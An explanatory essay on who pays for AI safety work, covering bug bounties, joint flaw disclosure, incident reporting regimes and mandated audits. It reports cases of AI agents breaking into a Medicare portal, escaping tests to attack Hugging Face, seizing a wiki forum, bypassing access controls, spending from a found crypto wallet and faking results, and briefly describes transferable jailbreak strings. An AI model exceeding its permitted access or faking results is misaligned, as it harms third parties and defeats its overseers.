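Good reports can overwhelm a project too. In mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg, who was already working 50 hours a week, was spending almost all day on them. On 26 October the project began handling all but the most serious flaws in public, hoping that others would share the work. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the less serious flaws.

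The model in *Crowdsearch* helps explain the duplicates that now fill such queues. If AI cuts the lowest cost of a search from $500 to $50, about 400 people search instead of 32, and somebody almost certainly finds the flaw. On average 20 people find it, so the company reads 20 reports and pays for one. The model assumes people search independently, so searchers who use the same AI tools probably submit even more duplicates.

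Some of the searching no longer needs a bounty. AI scanners led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted only one, which was minor. In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner found a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023. Anthropic paid for that search, which benefits everyone who uses curl.

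For a project like curl, it now makes more sense to pay people to check and fix reported bugs than to pay people to find them. Stenberg has asked the companies that build curl into their products to fund more developers, but doesn't expect many to do it. Google still runs a separate scheme that rewards people for improving the security of its open-source code rather than for reporting bugs. An AI developer has far more money than curl, but if it budgeted only for prizes, it would have the same backlog of reports.

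### When several models share a flaw

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd characters that made chatbots answer forbidden requests. They developed the strings on models anyone could download, then tried them on commercial ones. The attack often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, but it worked only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. One group's discovery could therefore help several companies. The researchers told all of them before publishing.

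Suppose a flaw affects all five developers and each would gain $8,000 from learning about it, but finding it takes $20,000 worth of work. No developer will offer $20,000 alone, even though the discovery is worth $40,000 to the five together. A researcher who could sell the report to each developer for $8,000 would have a good reason to look for the flaw.

Those five sales depend on secrecy. If the first buyer publishes the flaw or warns its rivals, the others no longer have to pay. Sharing a report quickly is best for users, but it reduces what the next researcher can expect to earn. A non-disclosure agreement can cause the opposite problem by stopping a researcher who has sold a flaw to one company from warning the rest.

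In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, that developers run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and that a shared system pass each report to everyone it affects. The proposal borrows from bounties but doesn't require developers to pay.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, is a working version of the form and the shared system. They first compared 12 existing ways to report a flaw. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and they found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors. FLARE-AI has six required questions. The reporter chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report, and the system sends it to them. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic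 and Google advised on the design.

This saves researchers from filling in the same details five times, and it could alert developers who would otherwise never hear of the flaw. Nobody has yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. It could also increase the number of bad reports developers receive, since a machine can now send the same one to dozens of recipients. It makes free riding easier too, because a developer with no bounty receives the same report as one that pays.

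Disclosure centres could raise some money by selling subscriptions to their reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that send out reports by tag, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to everything about its Llama 3.3 model. The paper presents tags as a way to route reports rather than as a source of income. A centre that charged for subscriptions would have to decide whether to warn a developer that hadn't paid. Refusing would protect the centre's income but leave that developer's users at greater risk.

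In a joint bounty, the five developers could each put in $4,000, pay the finder $20,000 once and all receive the report, leaving each of them $4,000 better off. If one refuses, the other four pay $5,000 each and gain $3,000 each, while the fifth gains $8,000 if the warning reaches it. Any industry fund has this free-rider problem, but a joint bounty is at least cheap to try, because the developers owe no reward until somebody finds a flaw.

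The Internet Bug Bounty is a precedent from ordinary software. It began in 2013 with backing from Microsoft and Facebook, and it rewarded people who found flaws in open-source programs that many companies used. From 2021, HackerOne ran it as a pool that several companies paid into, and a fifth of each reward went to the project that had to fix the flaw.

Those companies pooled money to protect code that none of them owned, whereas AI developers would be paying to expose weaknesses in their own products, and competitors would read the reports. The developers would probably want a neutral team to check each report and give the affected companies time to fix the flaw before anyone else saw the report. That team would need salaries even in months when it paid no prizes.

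## Who bears the cost of reporting incidents?

A developer usually loses by reporting harm its own system has caused, whereas an outside researcher can earn a bounty for reporting a flaw. The developer's staff have to work out what happened, the report may become evidence in a lawsuit, customers may leave, and regulators may start asking about other things. Other developers get the warning without taking on any of this work or risk.

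Suppose an incident report costs one of the five developers 12 and is worth 5 to each of the other four. The industry gains 8 overall, but the developer that reported loses the full 12 because it learns nothing from its own warning. A developer that paid 10 towards audits got 6 back, because it learned from them too.

Silence has a cost as well if the story comes out anyway. A developer that cares only about money will report if

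$$R < pS$$

where $R$ is the cost of reporting, $p$ the chance that somebody else exposes the incident, and $S$ the cost of exposure after keeping quiet. If $R$ is 12 and $S$ is 30, the chance of exposure has to be above 40%. Immunity for those who report lowers $R$, fines for those who don't raise $S$, and journalists, victims and auditors raise $p$.

### Why companies keep quiet

Economists took up the problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to tell each other about computer break-ins. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that choose how much to spend on security and how much of what they learn to share. In the simplest version, firm 1 spends

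$$\hat{x}_1=\frac{x_1^*-\theta_2 x_2^*}{1-\theta_1\theta_2}$$

where $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ are what each firm would spend alone, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the fractions they share. If each would spend 10 alone, firm 1 spends the following.

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | 6.7 | 10 |
| Firm 1 shares nothing | 5 | 10 |

When both firms share, each spends a third less and is just as secure. But if firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 receives no information and has to spend the full 10. Firm 1 benefits from half of that spending, so its own spending falls to 5. In the general model, the only equilibrium is for nobody to share. Reporting doesn't lose these firms customers or expose them to lawsuits, so their only reason to keep quiet is to free ride.

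Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's losses. If a breach costs 100 and would happen 10% of the time under the best arrangement, each firm receives 10 in advance and pays 100 whenever the other suffers a breach. A firm that withholds a useful warning would then lose money on average. It is hard to imagine Google agreeing to pay when OpenAI has an accident, and someone would have to measure every loss.

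Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more hopeful because they include customers. A firm's reports may leak and drive its customers away. In January 2003, for example, a security company cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, which it accused of passing its findings to third parties. But customers also have more confidence in firms that cooperate on security. In this model, firm $i$ shares information up to the point where

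$$2b_1\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_i}+b_2\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial s_i}=b_2\,d\,t_i$$

Here $s_i$ is how much firm $i$ shares, $t_i$ is its security spending, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two firms' losses from leaks. Customers' sensitivity to a firm's own price is $b_1$, their readiness to switch between the firms is $b_2$, and $d$ is how much firm $i$'s sharing raises confidence in the rival.

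Firms in this model share some of what they know but never everything. They share more if they are large or if their products are close substitutes. A report helps a rival by making its customers more confident, and the rival then raises its prices. This lets the firm that shared raise its own prices too, so customers pay for some of the sharing.

If $d$ is negative, nobody shares anything. That could happen in AI if people who hear about one company's rogue agents stop trusting every company's agents. If they only switch to a competitor, the company that reported loses business to its rivals.

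### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly escaped an accident while approaching Washington, and word of it stayed inside the company. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 crashed on a similar approach, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects reports of incidents and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

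The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, pays for the incident reporting system, but NASA has run it since 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then destroys the original reports. NASA says that no reporter's confidentiality has ever been breached.

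A pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, nor does it cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received nearly 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Many of the problems are mundane, such as a taxiway marking at Los Angeles airport that pilots might not see in bad weather. The airport agreed to repaint it.

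NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the contract cost at about $3 million a year each for ASRS and a similar system for railways. NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports, or about $24 each. Airlines forward 85% of them from their own reporting schemes, so they bear some of the cost too. People also spend half an hour, unpaid, on each report. Based on the filing's hours and wages, that time is worth $3.3 million a year across both systems, more than the government spends on either one.

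At that price, three years of aviation reports would cost less than the one inquiry that METR priced at $10 million. The comparison favors ASRS because its analysts mostly read reports and don't investigate them. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of the accounts and that many incidents go unreported, so the data are good for spotting hazards but poor for measuring trends. ASRS also can't order anyone to fix the hazards it finds.

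AI developers would find it harder than pilots to stay anonymous when reporting incidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from individuals, and one pilot is hard to identify among thousands. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, and a report of agents escaping a test and attacking Hugging Face would identify OpenAI without naming it. Immunity on the aviation model wouldn't have covered that attack, because it excludes accidents. Immunity could work better for near misses, especially if employees could report them without going through their employer.

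Protection for the data companies share would be closer to what AI developers need. The FAA moved in that direction in October 2026 with an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share (Ryan 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### Centres that members pay for

Other industries pay for their own warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which the US government began encouraging in 1998. Members usually pay a fee and receive alerts about attacks on other members. Nineteen technology companies announced an ISAC in January 2001. Each industry runs its own centre, so no single budget or number of reports can be compared with NASA's.

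Membership fees fund the centres but don't make members report incidents. Gordon and colleagues noted in 2003 that reporting was voluntary, that members worried about helping competitors, and that the little evidence available suggested minimal sharing. That evidence is old, and the centres have had more than twenty years to build trust, but members still have an incentive to use others' reports without submitting their own.

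Fees can also exclude people who have something to report. The centre for American state and local governments relied on federal money until September 2025, when that funding ended and it began charging for membership. A small town that can't afford to join loses the alerts, and the other members may never hear about an attack on it.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body funded by its members, AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2025 it announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it confidentially, so the public can't tell how much each company reports.

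### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

A separate EU duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most of these systems and until August 2028 for those inside products already covered by their own safety laws.

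| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its financial regulator | A yearly report from that office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
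| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No automatic publication | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption | The national regulator | No automatic publication | Set by each member state |

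For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million and California's is $1 million. California's fine would hardly affect such a company's decision whether to report an incident, though its managers might still dislike being caught breaking the law.

Keeping the reports private should make companies more willing to send them. But an annual summary is a slow way to warn other developers, who might be running the same kind of test that just went wrong. NASA's analysts screen each aviation report within five working days and can send an alert with the names removed.

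The American deadlines also start only once the developer knows about the incident. A company that doesn't check its logs has nothing to report, while one that searches carefully creates work and legal risk for itself. The duty to report therefore has to come with some duty to monitor systems and keep records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep agents' activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used, and give them to investigators on request.

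Members of Congress have proposed a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would create a national duty to report critical safety incidents, according to CFO Dive. The bill would also create a senior post for AI security in the Department of Commerce.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after failing to get unpublished data from another agency. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

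Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI disclosed the breach, using emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least 29 days later, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

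The 29 days were nearly twice California's deadline and almost ten times New York's. But California's law, SB 53, mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developer in dangerous ways. The Medicare breach, as OpenAI described it, probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California's emergency office, not Australia.

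Australia had to pay for part of the response. Government security analysts worked overnight to check the vulnerability, and the breach led to a task force and a rapid review. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. An AI incident law could address both problems by giving victims a right to prompt notice, separate from any report to a regulator.

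### Does disclosure get punished?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. By September it faced a Republican-led Senate investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*) and demands for information from senators of both parties (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). On 29 September a legal advocacy group sued to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the suit and a Senate hearing the next day, where the chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause.

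OpenAI's decision to disclose the attack did not cause all of this. According to Common Dreams, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have relied on it staying secret. The senators and the plaintiffs were also reacting to the attack itself, which would have been just as serious if a journalist had revealed it.

OpenAI stayed silent about another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki forum, until Reuters exposed it in early September and OpenAI had to respond (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first cases published under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI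 discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Bad publicity about the wiki may have sped this up, though OpenAI might have been planning it already.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's page listed 19 cases by 16 October. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI learned of many of them months later. The latest, from 6 October, was on the page within ten days. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation runs, which should make long delays less common.

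In the Medicare case, the delay caused much of the anger. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. If OpenAI had sent the same email in August, Albanese could still have complained about the breach, but not about the month's delay.

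These cases suggest that late disclosure costs more than early disclosure once an incident becomes public. They can't show whether hiding incidents saves money on average. Nobody outside a company can count the incidents it has kept hidden, so $p$ in the inequality is unknown. If only one hidden incident in ten comes out, the developer in the earlier example still saves money by keeping quiet.

The number of published incidents is a poor guide to which developer is safest, because a company with few may have safer agents or may not have looked as hard. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

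When one company discloses an incident, it can make disclosure easier for its rivals, which gives each company another reason to wait for somebody else to go first. After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had accessed the internet during an evaluation, and suggested that clearer instructions would probably have prevented it. Readers could then see such incidents as a problem for the industry and not just for OpenAI.

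### Who pays for public incident databases?

Governments fund the OECD, which runs an incident monitor that recorded the Grok affair. The publicly searchable AI Incident Database belongs to a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, and depends on volunteers, donations and support from partner organisations. Its editors sort reports, combine accounts of the same event and link to the original coverage.

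Both databases draw heavily on the news, so media companies and their readers pay for much of the work of finding incidents. Reuters paid reporters to uncover the wiki takeover, and any database that lists it now only has to pay for an editor's time. But a chatbot that regularly gives slightly bad medical advice may never be listed, because no single case is newsworthy.

Journalists also can't usually see the logs needed to work out why an agent misbehaved. METR's president told the September hearing that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate a case like the Hugging Face incident. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in outside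 specialists such as METR. Taxpayers would presumably fund it, and developers could no longer decide whether an investigation happens.

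## Do legally required audits solve the funding problem?

If every developer obeys a law requiring it to pay for an audit, first-order free riding on audits ends. The five developers in the game would each pay 10 and net 20, and none could get 24 by letting the others pay. But they could satisfy a loosely worded law with the superficial check, which cost 3 and from which nobody learned anything. If all five did that, each would lose 3, leaving them worse off than with no law. The check wouldn't win them contracts either, since every rival would have the same certificate.

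Someone has to catch companies that skip a required audit or buy a poor one, and this enforcement can suffer from second-order free riding. Careful developers and the public both benefit when a regulator catches a careless developer, but each can leave it to others to push for the regulator's budget. A legislature can fund enforcement through taxes, but it can also pass an audit law and assign the work to an agency with no spare staff.

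### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or assess employees for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), such an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category:

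$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most selected group that it selects}}$$

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post that figure and keep using the tool, though someone may sue the employer for discrimination under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar total of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

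The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. A company that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can see how much weight a recruiter gave the score. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, gives its score too little weight to need an audit, or is breaking the law.

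Wright and colleagues named this "null compliance", and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites it as the reason for the law's limited effect. For another study in 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered themselves exempt.

Employers could therefore keep free riding by paying for a legal opinion. Those that complied took a risk that the others avoided, because an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

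Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. That may have protected applicants from biased software or returned them to biased recruiters, whose decisions the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

### The 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". State taxpayers therefore paid for a check on the city's enforcement, and the regress of punishers has gone little further than this in practice.

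The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a perfect helpline wouldn't have brought in many complaints, since applicants seldom know why an employer rejected them.

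The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about some auditors' independence. If all 17 are real, the department caught about 6% of them. In the game, a developer that replaces a proper audit with a superficial one saves 7 but loses information worth 6 to it, so it gains 1. At a 6% detection rate, a fine would have to exceed 17 to deter the developer, even if the regulator reviewed every audit.

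Timko and Schmidt write that the department got the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The regulator was relying on searches that a university and a charity had paid for. Those searches had turned up companies that had published an audit, so the review missed employers that posted nothing, where one would expect the worst violations.

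Lack of money was only part of the problem. The department had an enforcement workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. In its reply, it cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it had no process for finding violations proactively. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up such a process, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

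The fines are large enough to justify buying an audit if employers expect to pay them. DLA Piper gives a maximum of $1,500 per violation per day, or nearly $550,000 for a year without an audit. If a proper audit cost $50,000, an employer that cared only about money would buy one as long as it thought the chance of paying the full fine was above about one in eleven. Few employers can have thought the chance was that high during the period the Comptroller reviewed.

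Enforcement may be improving. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department's commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. But the department is also pursuing junk fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so its investigators have to divide their time between these and bias audits. A later mayor could also cut the department's budget without changing Local Law 144.

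### Annual audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission publishes a list of the companies it has designated as meeting that threshold, so anyone can see which ones must be audited, and a platform can't quietly exempt itself the way a New York employer can.

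The platform chooses its auditor, within limits. The auditor can't have sold it other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did little good. The auditor's opinion on the platform's compliance can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The Commission and a national regulator receive the report, and the public gets a version without the confidential parts.

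The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The auditors did criticise the companies paying them, and gave negative opinions on particular duties. This is better than a system in which everyone passes, but the number of failures the auditors missed is unknown because nobody has repeated a random sample of their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

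The audits also did not lead to the first fine under the act. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 after an investigation it had opened in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. X was already subject to annual audits when Grok began producing sexualised images of real people. A yearly audit may examine such an episode afterwards, but it comes too late to stop a problem that develops over a single holiday.

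Before the first reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms would come to dominate this work. They based the warning on the law, the firms' responses to official consultations and the services the firms advertised. They feared that these firms would replace researchers' more ambitious methods with standardised ones, or lose those methods through subcontracting and tight deadlines. Large accounting and consulting firms did win major contracts in the first round. It is harder to say whether quality suffered, because no comparable set of audits by researchers exists.

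The act also helps researchers who have no client. Terzis and colleagues describe how regulators can require a platform to give data to "vetted researchers", who must belong to a research organisation and apply with a specific project. The platform has to supply the data or offer an effective alternative. The law therefore gives these researchers access that money alone couldn't buy, but someone else still pays their salaries.

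### State laws on frontier AI

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California's and New York's frontier AI laws contain no such requirement. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

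The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises or take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, how it has departed from them and how good its internal controls are.

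Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can also ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the information they protect. Officials might get the full text through a court case, but otherwise the auditor and the developer may be the only ones who read it.

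The auditor mostly checks the developer's own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act lists the subjects the plan must cover but lets the developer decide how strict to make it. A developer that breaks its plan can be fined. A demanding plan is more useful to the public but easier to break, so the safest plan legally is one that promises little.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a thorough audit cost $10 million a year, as much as METR's estimate for a two-month inquiry. A developer that skipped three annual audits and paid the maximum fine each time would spend $7 million instead of $30 million. The real gap is probably smaller, because a compliance audit should cost much less than METR's inquiry and a company might face more than one charge for the same lapse. Even so, the developers this law covers are more likely to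 fear a public lawsuit by the Attorney General than the fine.

Only the Attorney General can bring that lawsuit. The Illinois General Assembly foresaw part of the enforcement problem and made the covered developers share the cost of administering the act, but it is less clear that this money would pay for the Attorney General's lawyers. Fines go into one of the Attorney General's own funds, but they bring in nothing in a year when every developer complies.

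California made AI audits voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

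A designated auditor can accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. If somebody later sues the developer over harm from its system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives careful developers some reason to buy an audit, and official designation should make it easier to tell which certificates are meaningful. Developers with something to hide can still decline to be audited, so first-order free riding continues. The bill appropriates no money for the agency's work, although the state can still provide some in its budget.

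Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. The news site CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff advised lawmakers on these bills. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license AI auditors.

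### Conformity checks in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a company to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements, before selling the system. In most cases the company can do this itself. For some products, such as medical devices that already need outside approval, a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products, must assess the system. The manufacturer picks and pays the notified body, and can't lawfully sell the product without its certificate.

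Software that screens job applicants also counts as high-risk, but its developer can assess it internally. New York City therefore requires an outside audit of a hiring tool that the EU will let the developer check itself, once the postponed rules take effect. The European check is less independent but covers more subjects, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but it doesn't require a yearly outside audit. A voluntary code asks developers to use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. These powers are the closest thing to a public auditor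 that a developer can't choose or dismiss.

| Law | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who reads the report | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or its software supplier | The same company | The public sees a summary | Fines for a missing audit; none for a bad ratio |
| EU, Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | Regulators; the public sees an edited version | The platform must respond within a month; the Commission can fine it up to 6% of global revenue |
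| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The state and the public see redacted copies | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for skipping the audit or breaking its own plan |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | The law doesn't specify | No penalty; courts can consider the audit |
| EU AI Act, products that need outside approval | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The notified body; regulators on request | No certificate, so no lawful sale |

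In all the compulsory audits in the table, the audited company pays the auditor. The laws forbid the most obvious abuses, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but a company can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. Gujarat had required audits by law for more than a decade when Duflo and colleagues found that auditors had wrongly reported nearly 29% of readings as passes.

### Audits that miss the point

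A company can complete every step of a compulsory audit and learn nothing important. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules for Local Law 144 specify what the auditor has to report, but not how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different results on the same tool, and the employer can hire the one whose methods it prefers.

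The required figure can also be correct but misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between ratios for a whole pool of applicants and ratios for each type of job. Here is an invented example.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
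| Nurse | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool strongly favours one sex for each job, but the combined audit shows perfect equality. The guidance also allows a software supplier to pool data from several employers for a single auditor. Sharing one audit saves money, but averaging the data can hide one employer's bad results.

Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* for better mandates rather than fewer. They want professional auditors to follow set standards under government oversight and to examine a system's data, its model and how the company uses it. In one of their examples, an insurer's customers complain about high premiums in some parts of town. An auditor confirms the pattern with test applications, then uses access to the insurer's systems to trace it to old accident data from when more young drivers lived there. The public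 would have learned about the pattern from a ratio on a website, but not how to fix it.

Standards would narrow the choice of methods, but someone has to check that auditors follow them. The Gujarat experiment suggests repeating a random sample of each auditor's work. The Illinois act doesn't provide for this, although it requires an auditor's report to describe the methods used and list the staff involved, which would help anyone trying to repeat the work.

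### Small companies and scarce auditors

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. A $10 million audit would cost the smallest developer that Illinois covers 2% of its revenue, but a company with revenue of $10 billion only 0.1%. A start-up with revenue of $5 million couldn't pay for it. Without a size threshold, a law requiring audits might leave only the largest companies in the market.

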